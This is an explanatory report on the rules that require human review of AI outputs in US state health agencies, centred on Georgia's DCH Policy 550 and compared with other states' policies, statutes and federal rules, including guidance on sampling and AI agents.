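# Human review of AI outputs in US state health agencies: what must be checked before anyone acts

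## The rule and the agencies it binds

The Georgia Department of Community Health (DCH) licenses the state's health care facilities and runs its Medicaid program, which pays for health care for people with low incomes. Under a single sentence in the agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), AI outputs must be reviewed by a human "before being acted upon for any operational, legal, clinical, financial, or programmatic purpose." Version 1.0 of the policy, which the agency numbers Policy 550, took effect on 8 December 2025.

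An AI output is anything an AI system produces that staff may use, such as a text, summary, score, flag, recommendation or decision. The policy does not define "output".

The review sentence is stricter than the other principles in its list. Most of them describe how AI "should" be designed or used, and only this one uses the word "must". It also requires review before action, so a supervisor who reads a denial letter a week after it went out has not met the requirement. The duty covers only outputs that someone acts on, so an employee who has a system draft ten versions of a memo needs to review only the one that goes into use.

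Policy 550 binds DCH employees, contractors, vendors and other outside service providers who build, buy, configure, manage or use AI on the agency's behalf. It covers AI features in ordinary office software and cloud services as well as custom systems. The listed uses include administrative processing, case management, cybersecurity and "any automation that uses DCH data or produces outputs influencing DCH decisions." The last item is broad enough to cover a vendor's analytics tool that no DCH employee ever opens, if its results shape what DCH does.

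Enforcement is more uneven. Personnel who violate any agency policy face discipline up to dismissal, which can deter employees but not software companies. DCH has to rely on its contracts to enforce the policy against outside firms. The policy requires collaboration agreements for AI projects to define each party's roles and responsibilities, so those agreements could include a duty to review.

### What the policy leaves open

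Someone who has to carry out the review will find little in Policy 550 on how to do it. It leaves five practical matters unsettled:

- Who may review. The policy requires "a human" and sets no job title, professional license or level of seniority. Nothing stops the employee who asked the system for an answer from being the one who reviews it. The only training duty is annual AI awareness training for all employees and contractors who use AI.
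- What the reviewer must check. There is no standard for comparing an output with its sources, with the law or with the person's file.
- How long review should take. The policy sets no minimum time and no ceiling on how many outputs one person may clear in a day.
- What record proves it. DCH must document each AI system's purpose, the roles of the people responsible for it and the training they received. None of that would tell an auditor whether anyone reviewed a particular output.
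- Whether anything is exempt. The policy lists no exemptions and does not grade outputs by risk.

The missing time and standard matter most because, without them, a signature can pass for a review. In 2026, Georgia state representative Todd Jones raised this problem about a bill to stop health insurers from basing coverage decisions solely on AI. He warned a House committee that a clinician could "review it for a microsecond and sign it without truly making that review", according to WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI*. His objection applies more strongly to Policy 550, which does not require the reviewer to be a clinician.

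The lack of exemptions can make Policy 550 too strict. Security software often blocks suspicious logins within moments, without human review. The policy covers cybersecurity tools, so a literal reading would bar DCH from letting an AI-based tool do this. The agency is unlikely to have intended that, but the text makes no exception. Louisiana's health secretary, Bruce Greenstein, has described an approach that depends on the task. He told the public radio station WWNO, for *The Louisiana health department is considering AI to save money* (2026), that he expects extra caution "where the robot takes the place of decision-making for the human" and more room to experiment with administrative tasks.

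Some of these gaps may close when DCH reviews Policy 550, which it must do every year. The first review is due in December 2026. The policy's revision history lists only version 1.0, and no later version appears to have been public by early October 2026. DCH has revised a companion policy on managing its security program, which was at version 1 in the Georgia Department of Community Health's *Program Management (PM)* (2023) and at version 3 in the Georgia Department of Community Health's *Program Management (PM)* (2025).

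One likely change is to the definition of AI. Policy 550 defines AI by its "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", while the statewide policy it refers to, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Responsible Use (PS-23-001)* (2023), now also includes "content" in its definition. Anyone citing the DCH clause should check the version number first.

### What state health agencies do

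States divide health work differently, but the main jobs are similar. State agencies run Medicaid, pay claims from doctors and hospitals, license and inspect facilities, and run public health programs such as infectious disease tracking. Some also treat patients in state-owned hospitals. WWNO noted that the Louisiana health department's website covers everything from Medicaid to oyster harvesting.

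Georgia divides state health work among three agencies, according to the Georgia Budget & Policy Institute's *Georgia Health Primer for State Fiscal Year 2026*. The Department of Community Health (DCH) handles health coverage and regulates facilities. The Department of Public Health supports 159 county health departments and works on disease prevention. The Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Disabilities operates the state hospitals and runs evaluation and treatment programs for the courts. Policy 550 binds only DCH and those working on its behalf, so it does not cover a state hospital psychiatrist who uses an AI summary of a patient's chart, though another rule might.

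DCH is still by far the largest of the three. According to GBPI, Georgia budgeted almost $7.7 billion in state funds for the three agencies in fiscal year 2026, including about $5.6 billion for DCH. About 94% of DCH's state money goes to Medicaid and PeachCare for Kids, the state's children's coverage program, which together cover about 2 million people.

The same review clause applies to the rest of the department, whose work is more varied than its budget suggests. The Georgia Department of Community Health's *Divisions/Offices* lists a division that inspects and licenses more than 15,000 facilities, and a health plan for state employees and teachers with more than 660,000 members. It also lists a general counsel, an inspector general who investigates fraud, and offices for rural health and health planning.

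### Medicaid, fee-for-service and managed care

Medicaid covers health care and long-term care for people with low incomes, including many children, older adults and people with disabilities. *Medicaid 101*, a primer from the health policy research organization KFF, explains that the federal government and the states finance the program jointly and that each state runs its own program within federal rules. Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program together had 72.9 million enrollees in July 2026, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*.

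In fee-for-service Medicaid, the state pays providers directly for each service, so the state or its contractor decides whether to approve a request for care and whether to pay the claim.

In managed care, the state pays a health plan a fixed amount per enrollee and the plan pays the providers, according to *Provider payment and delivery systems* by MACPAC, Congress's advisory commission on Medicaid. The plan, often a private insurer, also decides on its enrollees' requests for services. KFF's *10 Things to Know About Medicaid Managed Care* (2026) reports that 78% of Medicaid enrollees were in comprehensive managed care plans in July 2024.

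Both arrangements can apply to the same person because states often keep dental care, behavioral health or transport to appointments out of the plans' contracts. A plan may then decide one of an enrollee's requests and the state another.

For Policy 550, the difference determines who holds the AI tool. Georgia uses both arrangements. Its Pathways to Coverage program provides Medicaid to low-income adults who meet a work or activity requirement. In a report to the federal government, the Georgia Department of Community Health (2025) named three plans that participate in the program: Amerigroup Community Care, CareSource Georgia and Peach State Health Plan.

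The review clause probably binds managed care plans when they handle Georgia Medicaid requests, because a plan is a contractor and its decisions about Medicaid enrollees look like work on DCH's behalf. But Policy 550 does not mention managed care plans, and a plan could argue that a tool it uses across its whole business falls outside the policy. A reviewer at a plan should therefore look for the duty in the plan's contract with the state, because DCH could enforce it through that contract.

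### An output for each of the five purposes

Policy 550 names five purposes without defining them. A call center provides an example of an operational purpose. Nikhil Deshpande, Georgia's chief digital and AI officer, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that call center employees in one project use AI to find answers to callers' questions quickly (*Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI without stifling innovation*, 2026). The output is the suggested answer, which the employee can review before repeating it.

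Louisiana is considering a different design, in which AI would answer calls itself and callers could still choose to speak to a person. No one would review the AI's answers before callers heard them. Greenstein estimated savings of up to 25% on two call centers that cost over $40 million a year. Whether Georgia's clause would forbid this design depends on who "acts" when a caller follows wrong advice, which the clause does not specify.

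A legal output might be an AI summary of a federal regulation that a DCH lawyer uses to prepare for a hearing. The general counsel's office researches state and federal law and supports the department in administrative cases, so an invented or outdated rule in the summary could end up in the department's argument.

In an agency that mostly pays for care, the clinical purpose will usually concern coverage. A typical output is a recommendation on prior authorization, the payer's approval that a provider needs before giving certain services, items or drugs. Nearly half of the states with managed care plans told KFF in a 2025 survey that they knew of at least some plans using AI in this process. Fewer than a quarter of states required plans to disclose it, and a state cannot check how well a plan's staff review a tool's outputs if it doesn't know the plan uses the tool.

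An output used for a financial purpose could flag a provider's claim as suspicious during prepayment review, when the state examines a claim before paying it. The Georgia Department of Community Health (2026) announced in its *Medicaid Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Prevention Updates* that it would seek information from vendors on review before and after payment, including on "state-of-the-art technologies." The announcement does not mention AI, though vendors may well offer it.

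Programmatic outputs inform decisions about whole programs. Georgia Tech's *Rural Evaluation and Analytics for Community Health* (2026) describes an AI platform that gives policymakers tools for deciding where health care resources go in rural Georgia. Such an output might rank counties by need. Because the ranking names no patient, an error is easy to miss, but it could send a clinic to the wrong county. For public health agencies, TechTarget's *CHAI launches AI adoption support for public health agencies* lists similar planned pilots in predicting waves of drug use and analyzing community feedback.

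The five categories overlap. For example, refusing to pay for an operation is both a clinical and a financial decision. Policy 550 applies the same duty to all five, but a decision's category affects what a competent reviewer needs to know.

### Review before, during and after

People use "human oversight" for three different arrangements. Suppose an AI system recommends denying a patient's request for physical therapy.

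In review before action, a nurse reads the request and the recommendation, and no denial goes out until she approves it. This is commonly called a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. If the nurse catches a mistake, it takes some of her time, and the patient may never learn of it.

Under monitoring, the system issues decisions by itself while a supervisor who can stop it watches its overall behavior, such as whether denials of therapy have doubled since last month. Monitoring can expose patterns that a reviewer of single cases would miss, but it does not protect individual patients, because nobody has looked at their requests. Some of the data for monitoring now exists. KFF notes that from June 2026 states must report each managed care plan's prior authorization figures to the federal government, including denial rates, decision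 times and the share of requests approved after appeal.

After-the-fact review takes place through an appeal, a hearing or an audit, once the decision has taken effect. By then the patient has already gone without therapy, and to appeal, she must understand the notice and contest it in time. *Georgia lawmaker files bill to ban AI use for health coverage decisions*, published by Becker's, describes a January 2024 bill under which a person would review AI-based decisions on public assistance afterward and could override them. The bill would also have barred action on health care based solely on AI results.

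Policy 550 requires the first arrangement, and neither of the others can replace it. An agency does not comply if it lets a system deny requests and offers a prompt appeal, or if it only watches a dashboard. But the policy does not require anyone to monitor whether the reviewers catch mistakes. The Georgia Department of Community Health (DCH) has a separate monitoring policy, *Assessment, Authorization and Monitoring (CA)* (2025), but it covers the security of information systems. A nurse who approved every recommendation without reading it would violate Policy 550, but neither policy requires a check that would reveal this.

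## Which policies and laws require review

Four sets of rules can apply to an AI output in a state health agency: the agency's own policy, a standard from the state's technology office, a state statute, and federal rules. They can all apply at once, so an agency that follows its own policy can still break a stricter statewide standard. Whoever is responsible for an output has to check all four.

For each rule, there are four things to establish:

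- Whom it binds. A statewide standard may leave out departments led by elected officials, and a federal memorandum may bind only federal agencies.
- Which tools it covers. Some rules cover all AI. Others cover only generative AI, which produces new content such as text, images or software code.
- What triggers review. The trigger may be acting on an output, publishing it, making a final decision or denying a request.
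- Whether the text is current. New York struck a human review duty from its law in February 2025, and a labor federation later described the duty as still in force.

### Georgia's statewide standards

Policy 550 of the Georgia Department of Community Health (DCH) cites one statewide document, the AI policy PS-23-001. It does not mention two other statewide documents that contain more detailed review duties. Both apply to DCH because they cover every state department except a few, such as those led by elected constitutional officers.

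The broader of the two, SS-23-002 (Georgia Technology Authority [GTA], 2023), covers all AI tools. The "business owner" or someone the agency designates must review and approve AI-generated content before the agency publishes it or uses it to make a decision. Agencies must check outputs against reliable sources and consider each output's context, audience and potential impact. They must also record each tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, and any action they took on the results. These rules give a DCH reviewer at least a basic standard for checking outputs, which Policy 550 lacks.

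SS-23-002 also requires "a system of checks and balances involving multiple reviewers" but does not specify which outputs need more than one. An agency could reasonably reserve the second reviewer for outputs that could do serious damage, since having two people read every AI-drafted email would make little sense.

The other document, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* (PS-25-001, 2025), took effect on 1 July 2025 and covers only generative AI. It requires "qualified personnel" to review and validate all generated content before an agency uses it in any official capacity. The standard defines them as subject-matter employees who would have been responsible for the content without the AI tool. For example, if a benefits specialist would normally write a notice, she must review the AI's draft, and an IT colleague who knows the tool well could not do it in her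 place.

This definition includes only state employees, which is a problem for work that DCH has outsourced. Read literally, it would prevent a contractor's nurse from validating an AI-written summary of a patient's file. GTA may not have intended that, but a contract manager should ask before relying on the contractor's own reviewers.

PS-25-001 also requires agencies to label generated content with the name of the tool, a summary of the prompt or task, and the identity of the employee who reviewed or edited it. Agencies must retain the prompts, responses and reviews. An auditor could use these records to check whether anyone reviewed a particular notice.

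The standard requires agencies to set up human-in-the-loop workflows "especially for moderate- and high-risk use cases." Low-risk content is not exempt, because the preceding sentence in the standard covers all generated content. A use is high-risk if it could affect legal rights, access to benefits, public safety or public trust, so most generative AI work on individual Medicaid cases would count as high-risk. The standard does not define moderate risk.

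PS-25-001 prohibits agencies from using generative AI to make eligibility decisions, even with careful review. Agencies also may not enter protected health information into a generative tool without formal approval from GTA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, and Policy 550 separately requires approval from DCH's chief information security officer. A DCH employee therefore needs both approvals before using a chatbot to summarize an applicant's medical file.

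The standard is less consistent about chatbots that serve the public. It allows them to help answer common questions if the agency labels the answers as AI-generated and gives people a way to reach a human. But staff cannot review each answer before the public reads it, which conflicts with the duty to review all generated content before official use. An agency could avoid the conflict by having staff approve a fixed set of answers in advance.

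A fraud score or similar prediction probably falls outside PS-25-001 because it is not new content as the standard describes it. SS-23-002 and Policy 550 still apply.

### Four ways to word the duty

State health agencies and their regulators word the duty to review AI outputs in four main ways. Applying all four to the same output shows most clearly how they differ.

The broadest wording covers every output that staff use. Georgia's DCH requires review before anyone acts on an output. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) also requires review before anyone disseminates one, so an employee who merely forwards an unreviewed summary to colleagues would break New Mexico's rule but not Georgia's. New Mexico also requires reviewers to check accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security. Unlike DCH, it has a process for granting exceptions.

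Kentucky's Cabinet for Health and Family Services requires review at a later point, before a final decision or publication. Its staff must also follow the Commonwealth Office of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), which binds all of Kentucky's executive branch agencies and requires human review of generative AI responses before anyone acts on them or disseminates them. An agency needs the technology office's approval for any exception.

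Oregon matches the depth of review to the risk. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer of a low-risk internal output scans it and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong. For repetitive batch work, checking a sample may be enough. Uses the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed review requirements and specific safeguards.

The narrowest review requirements apply only to denials. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal rules for Medicaid managed care require an individual with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services. Some state laws allow only licensed clinicians to make adverse determinations, which are full or partial denials of a requested health service.

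Suppose an AI tool reads a Medicaid enrollee's request for a power wheelchair and recommends a decision. It also summarizes the request for an internal staff meeting.

| Wording of the duty | Recommendation to approve | Recommendation to deny | Summary for the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output (Georgia DCH, New Mexico) | Review before the approval goes out | Review before the denial goes out | New Mexico: review before sharing it. Georgia DCH: review if someone will act on it |
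| Final decisions and publication (Kentucky's health cabinet) | Review before the decision is final | Review before the decision is final | No review under the cabinet's own wording, but the statewide policy requires it before sharing |
| Scaled to risk (Oregon) | Probably a detailed review, because the decision affects a person's benefits | Probably a detailed review, for the same reason | A check of the facts that would cause harm if wrong |
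| Denials only (Medicaid managed care rules) | No review | A person with appropriate expertise must make the decision | No review |

The wordings differ most on approvals. A denial-only rule directs reviewers' time to the decisions most likely to hurt patients, since a wrong approval usually costs the payer money instead. But it misses harm that occurs without a denial, such as a longer wait for a patient whose urgent request the tool wrongly marks as routine.

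If review waits until the final decision, the reviewer may see only the AI's summary, and if that summary omits a diagnosis, the recommendation can still look sound. Review under New Mexico's wording is more likely to catch the mistake early, although it takes more staff time.

### State statutes on government use of AI

A statute is harder to change than a policy and can bind many agencies at once. Few states have passed a statute requiring human review of government AI, and the best-known one no longer requires it.

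New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, would have let state agencies use automated decision-making systems for public benefits only under "continued and operational meaningful human review." The same condition applied to other uses that materially affect a person's rights, safety or welfare. The act covered systems that learn from data as well as algorithms that follow if-then rules written by people.

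It also contained an unusually complete definition of review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. An agency writing its own procedure could still use this definition.

The duty never took effect. It was due to begin a year after the act became law, but New York State Senate bill S822 (2025) deleted both the duty and the definition. Byte Back, a newsletter that tracks AI legislation, reported that Hochul signed the change on 14 February 2025. The NYS AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of labor unions, still wrote in a later memo that the February amendment required human review of AI systems. New York bills print deleted text in brackets alongside the new text, so a hurried reader could mistake the old clause for current law.

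New York then went through a similar sequence with another law. LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025) records that a law on automated decision-making by government agencies was signed on 19 December 2025. Less than a month later, the New York State Senate (2026) took up S8831, a bill to repeal the main article that law had added. BillTrack50 (2026) gives the bill's enactment date as 13 February 2026.

New York's remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. The state must publish an inventory of agencies' AI systems that materially affect the public, including those used in health care and in decisions on eligibility for benefits. Simple rules-based systems are exempt. A separate provision, which expires on 1 July 2028, prohibits the state from transferring its employees' existing duties to an AI system. This may keep caseworkers in charge of decisions they already make, but it does not require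 them to check the AI output they use.

Kentucky's statute requires review indirectly. The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, which codifies part of Senate Bill 4 and took effect on 24 March 2025, directs a state committee to develop policies that require people to review the outputs of generative and high-risk AI systems and intervene where needed. How much review an output gets depends on how the agency uses it and what could go wrong. The policies must cover any department, program or cabinet that uses the state's information technology, including the health cabinet. The statute does not define review, so the details depend on the technology office's policy.

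That policy bars state agencies from using high-risk systems at all, whereas the statute allows agencies to use them in consequential decisions if they have a risk management program. The policy counts a system as high-risk if it is a substantial factor in deciding whether someone receives a service. The wheelchair tool's recommendation would probably meet that test, so a Kentucky agency should ask whether it may use the tool before planning the review. The policy exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, such as sorting the documents in a request.

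For generative AI, the policy also forbids staff from using responses verbatim or relying on them to make final decisions. Taken literally, the ban on verbatim use requires an employee to reword an AI-drafted paragraph even if she finds it correct. Rewording may force her to read the paragraph more closely, but it could also introduce errors.

Montana's review duty is much shorter and applies directly to agencies. Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025) requires a human "in an appropriate responsible position" to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties, privileges or immunities, and the reviewer must be able to reject or modify it. The duty covers favorable decisions as well as denials. Ungovr's *Montana*, an unofficial summary of the state's AI laws, gives the effective date as 1 October 2025 and describes the law as covering state and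 local agencies, which would include the state health department.

The section does not define review or specify when it must take place, so an agency might argue that reviewing a decision after it has gone out is enough. That argument is weak, because a reviewer can do little to modify a recommendation that someone has already carried out. The Georgia and New Mexico policies, by contrast, rule it out.

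Montana is more permissive about published material than Georgia, where PS-25-001 requires both review and a label. Montana Code Annotated's *Required disclosures by government entities* (2025) requires agencies to label AI-produced material only if no suitable person has reviewed it. Montana's health department could therefore post an unreviewed AI-written page about vaccines if it labeled the page as AI-produced.

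New Hampshire also has a statute, House Bill 1688 of 2024, that covers state agencies' use of AI and mentions human review. Agencies there should check its current text before relying on their own policies.

### The federal position

No general federal rule requires state health agencies to review AI outputs, and two documents cited as creating that duty do not create it. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a plan on the use of automated systems in public benefit programs. The plan rested on an executive order by President Biden, which the Trump administration has rescinded, according to KFF. States can still use the plan as advice, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

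The other document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025. It binds only federal agencies, so it can govern how the federal Medicaid agency uses AI in its own work, but it does not apply to a state Medicaid agency or its contractors.

The federal rules that bind states are mostly program rules that do not mention AI. According to KFF, current Medicaid regulations do not directly address automation in prior authorization. A qualified individual must make managed care denials, whatever software the plan uses. States can add duties, such as disclosing the use of AI, through their contracts with the plans.

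The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. Congressional Republicans failed in 2025 to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In July 2025, a federal action plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the administration released a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt, or override, "cumbersome" state laws. KFF described the framework in May 2026 as a set of recommendations for legislation, so it did not override any state law by itself.

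These efforts pose little direct threat to a state's rules for its own agencies. The December order called for the administration to propose preemption to Congress, but excluded state laws on state governments' own procurement and use of AI. Requiring public employees to check their work is also different in practice from regulating an AI company. Policy 550 does not restrict what a developer may build or sell to anyone else.

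State laws on how private insurers use AI are more exposed to federal preemption, which KFF warns could nullify state protections in prior authorization and claims review. A state that wants its Medicaid plans to review AI outputs may therefore be safer requiring this in their contracts, where the state acts as a buyer, than relying only on its insurance laws.

### Who can enforce each layer

Agencies enforce their own policies mainly through discipline. Unlike Georgia's policy, New Mexico's also sets sanctions for vendors and contractors, which include losing access and having their contracts terminated. In both states, a supervisor has to discover that someone skipped the review before the agency can discipline anyone or impose sanctions.

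Under SS-23-002, the Georgia Technology Authority's (GTA) information security office or the state's chief information officer can order an agency to stop using an AI tool whose outputs put data at risk, damage the state's reputation or have malicious consequences. The agency must then shut the tool down immediately and investigate. Employees who violate SS-23-002 can lose their jobs, and vendors can lose their contracts. PS-25-001 allows GTA to revoke access to generative AI tools when an agency fails to follow the policy's requirements.

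GTA's audits may not uncover undetected problems, because SS-23-002 requires them for AI tools already "determined to be out of compliance". PS-25-001 requires each agency to audit its own generative AI systems every year for accuracy, bias and security weaknesses. Neither standard requires an audit of whether human reviewers are catching errors.

Kentucky's technology office leaves enforcement largely to each agency, which can dismiss employees who break the policy. The office may charge an agency for fixing the resulting problems. The legislature receives an annual report that lists the AI systems in use and gives the reasons for approving or rejecting requests to use AI. Legislators could question an agency about a listed system, but the report does not have to include evidence of individual reviews.

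Neither Kentucky's statute nor Montana's review section expressly lets a person sue over a failure to review an AI output, but Kentucky requires agencies to offer a way to appeal consequential decisions that involve AI. Elsewhere, a person who loses benefits would probably have to challenge the decision itself and argue that the missing review is a reason to overturn it. That argument should be stronger under a statute like Montana's than under an internal policy like Policy 550, which is addressed to DCH's staff and contractors.

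A court case can also succeed without any law on AI. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of using an automated process, with no human review, to deny claims in bulk without evaluating the medical need in each one. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for people whose claims the administrator had improperly denied. The case concerned employer health plans, so it sets no rule for Medicaid. But the government relied on existing duties to evaluate claims individually and did not have to show that the software was AI.

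## Deciding which outputs need review, and how closely

Staff who must review AI outputs before acting on them need to know which tools count as AI, what counts as an output, and what counts as acting on one. Georgia's Policy 550 defines "AI" but not "output" or "acting on." If the Department of Community Health (DCH) doesn't define those terms, employees will interpret them differently.

### What counts as AI

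The definition in Policy 550 first covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward objectives people have set. That would include a spreadsheet that checks whether an applicant's income is under the limit. The next sentence is narrower, describing systems that build models "through automated analysis" and use them to produce options, which a spreadsheet formula does not do.

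The spreadsheet only follows if-then rules, and Policy 550 is ambiguous about whether it covers such software. The second half of its definition seems to exclude it, but the Georgia Department of Community Health also lists "automated decision systems" in the policy's statement of purpose. A cautious agency would include rules-based software whenever it decides something about a person. But rechecking every result would be a poor use of time, because a wrong income limit produces the same mistake in every file. Testing the rule on a range of cases before the agency uses it would catch more errors.

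Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers only generative AI and agentic AI, which pursues goals and takes actions with little human intervention. It excludes if-then automation, sorting and filtering, systems that use only statistics or machine learning, and basic features of common products, such as predictive text in a word processor.

Oregon's list is easier to apply than Georgia's definition, but it sorts tools by technique rather than by how they can affect people. The policy covers an AI-drafted invitation to a staff lunch but not a machine-learning score that leads a Medicaid agency to hold a clinic's payments.

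DCH must already review and approve every AI system before use, including AI features inside larger applications. During that review, it could record which functions of each product count as AI.

### When someone has acted on an output

Software can act on an output too. If one program produces a score and another program uses it to close a case, the agency has acted on an output that nobody reviewed.

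A workable test for whether an output needs review is whether it changes anything outside the tool. For example, a record may change, a message may leave the agency, money may move, or a person may wait longer for a decision.

An agency can also act on an output by not reviewing a case. If a fraud tool flags 200 of 50,000 claims and the agency pays the other 49,800 without review, it has relied on the tool for those claims too. Reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of the tool, but an agency that reviews only the flagged claims won't learn from its reviews what the tool misses.

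### Hard cases for a literal reading

**Office software.** An employee who accepts a suggested phrase in an email has already seen it, so reviewing it takes no extra effort. In many cases, the State of Oregon counts an existing step, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, as the review. That makes sense for a phrase, but sending a ten-page summary is little evidence that anyone checked it. A junk mail filter is harder to review because it can hide a provider's message before anyone reads it.

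**Security alerts.** When an analyst investigates a tool's alert, that investigation is the review. But a literal reading of Policy 550 forbids automatic blocking. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists intrusion prevention and malware detection as lower-risk uses on the condition that they have "appropriate human review", but it does not explain how anyone would review an instant block. DCH would do better to exempt blocks that staff can lift quickly, and have an analyst review them soon afterward.

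**Text recognition on faxed forms.** If software misreads a monthly income of $1,900 as $19,000, the eligibility system will treat the applicant as earning too much. Text recognition probably counts as AI in Georgia, because the software predicts which characters are on the page. The Arkansas Office of State Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers it more clearly, because it includes perception among the tasks that make a system AI. Read literally, Georgia's clause requires an employee to compare every field with the image, which might take as long as typing the form. The employee could instead compare the fields that decide the case, such as income and household size, and sample the rest.

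**Queue order.** A tool ranks pending applications and caseworkers start at the top. The applicant at the bottom may wait weeks longer, even though nobody has denied the application. Staff act on the ranking as soon as they open the first file, and no one can review one applicant's position without looking at the others. The agency can approve the ranking method before using it and set a maximum wait, after which a case moves to the top. A caseworker should also regularly read some files from the bottom.

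### What should fix the depth of review

Policy 550 applies the same duty to all of these outputs but doesn't require the same effort for each. The minimum effort should depend on how severe the harm from an error could be and whether it can be reversed. A wrong date in meeting minutes is a nuisance, while a wrong denial can leave someone without home care for weeks, and restoring the care later doesn't undo the harm from that gap.

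An output that affects many people can justify a longer review. A letter template, for example, can justify more time than a letter to one household, because an error in the template reaches everyone who gets a letter made from it.

How closely to review an output also depends on whether it favors the person it affects. Wrong denials usually hurt people more than wrong approvals do, so some agencies let software approve benefits or services automatically but send possible denials to a human reviewer. Wrong approvals still need some checking because the people who receive them have little reason to report them.

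Finally, errors differ in how likely they are to be caught later. Accountants will probably find a payment total that doesn't add up when they reconcile the books. But a diagnosis missing from a summary may never be noticed, so review before action may be the only chance to catch it.

Oregon uses simpler triggers. It treats a use as higher-risk if its audience is public, if it involves confidential or regulated data, or if it can affect someone's rights or safety. Staff can check for these triggers on a form before a project starts. But the triggers do not cover reversibility or hidden errors, so they work better for deciding which projects need approval than how closely to read one output.

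The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) adds requirements for a testing plan with pass/fail thresholds and a monitoring plan with criteria for rolling the system back. Public-facing uses also need a published disclosure that shows where people review the outputs. Oregon is still developing some of the specifications. The plans and disclosure would help an agency judge a tool, but a reviewer would still need instructions for individual cases.

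The table applies the five factors to six common uses. The ratings are judgments, and an agency should adjust them to its own programs.

| Use | Severity of an error | Can staff undo it? | People affected | Favors or disfavors | Would the error show later? | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | Low | Yes | A few employees | Neither | Usually, because attendees notice | The organizer scans names, dates and decisions |
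| Web page on renewing coverage | High if readers miss a deadline | The page, yes; lost coverage, not always | Possibly thousands | Either | Slowly, through complaints | A specialist checks every factual statement against the current rules |
| Text recognition on faxed applications | High if it changes eligibility | Yes, before the decision | One per form, more if the fault repeats | Either | Sometimes | An employee checks the deciding fields on every form and samples the rest |
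| Ranking of pending applications | High if an urgent case waits | No, the time is gone | Everyone in the queue | Disfavors those at the bottom | Rarely | A manager approves the method and a maximum wait; a caseworker samples the bottom |
| Recommendation to deny a service | High | Partly, on appeal | One patient | Disfavors | Often only if the patient appeals | A qualified reviewer reads the full request and makes her own decision |
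| Fraud flag that would hold a provider's payments | High for a small clinic | The payment, yes; a closure, no | The provider and its patients | Disfavors | Usually, because the provider objects | An investigator examines the underlying records before any hold |

An agency is most likely to underestimate how much review the web page and the ranking need, because neither looks like a decision about a person.

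### When a sample is enough

Oregon allows staff to review a sample of outputs when the process is repetitive, as in text recognition, but it doesn't specify a sample size.

Suppose an agency scans 50,000 forms, and an employee checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the forms were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which means that anywhere from zero to about 500 of the forms could be wrong.

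A quick way to get the upper limit after a perfect sample is to divide three by the number of items checked:

| Forms checked, no errors found | Error rate could be as high as | Wrong forms possible in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 5,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 50 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 forms. Batch size barely changes this percentage, but the number of wrong forms it represents grows with the batch. In a batch of 500,000, an error-free sample of 300 would mean that up to about 5,000 forms could still be wrong.

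These figures assume that the employee notices every error in the sample. If she catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 1,000 wrong forms in the batch of 50,000.

A random sample can also miss errors that cluster. If one county's fax machine garbles 100 of the 50,000 forms, more than half of all possible random samples of 300 will include none of them. The agency can reduce this risk by sampling each source separately and checking every form that the software marks as hard to read.

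Sampling is reasonable when the items are alike, a single error does little harm, and staff can correct it. The employee should finish checking the sample before the agency uses the batch, and the agency should decide beforehand how many errors will rule out using it. Sampling is a bad substitute for reading every denial, because each wrong denial it misses leaves a person wrongly refused.

Sampling also faces a legal obstacle in Georgia, because a sample of 300 leaves 49,700 outputs that no human has reviewed, and Policy 550 has no exception for them. DCH should amend the policy before it relies on sampling.

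### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, quoted in Mondaq's *Managing Agentic AI In Real‑World Use*, describes agents as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". An agent that handles a Medicaid renewal might read a pay stub, look up wages, update the income record, draft a notice and send it.

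Each step uses the output of the one before, so there is no natural pause for review. If the agent takes 20 steps per renewal and handles 500 renewals a day, reviewing every step means 10,000 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of work. If an employee reviews only the notice, the agent will have changed the income record before the review begins.

Eight state governments reported having some of these tools in production, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. NASCIO expects most states to adopt them gradually, sometimes by giving an existing tool more responsibility. An agency could therefore lose its review step without buying a new tool.

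Oklahoma has the most detailed state rules. Its *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* took effect on 30 July 2026. It grades agents from level 0, where they only observe, to level 5, where they delegate work to other agents. At level 2, an agent prepares actions and a person approves them before they happen. From level 3, an agent can act within set rules, and the agency needs continuous monitoring, an entry in a state registry and approval from the state's chief information officer.

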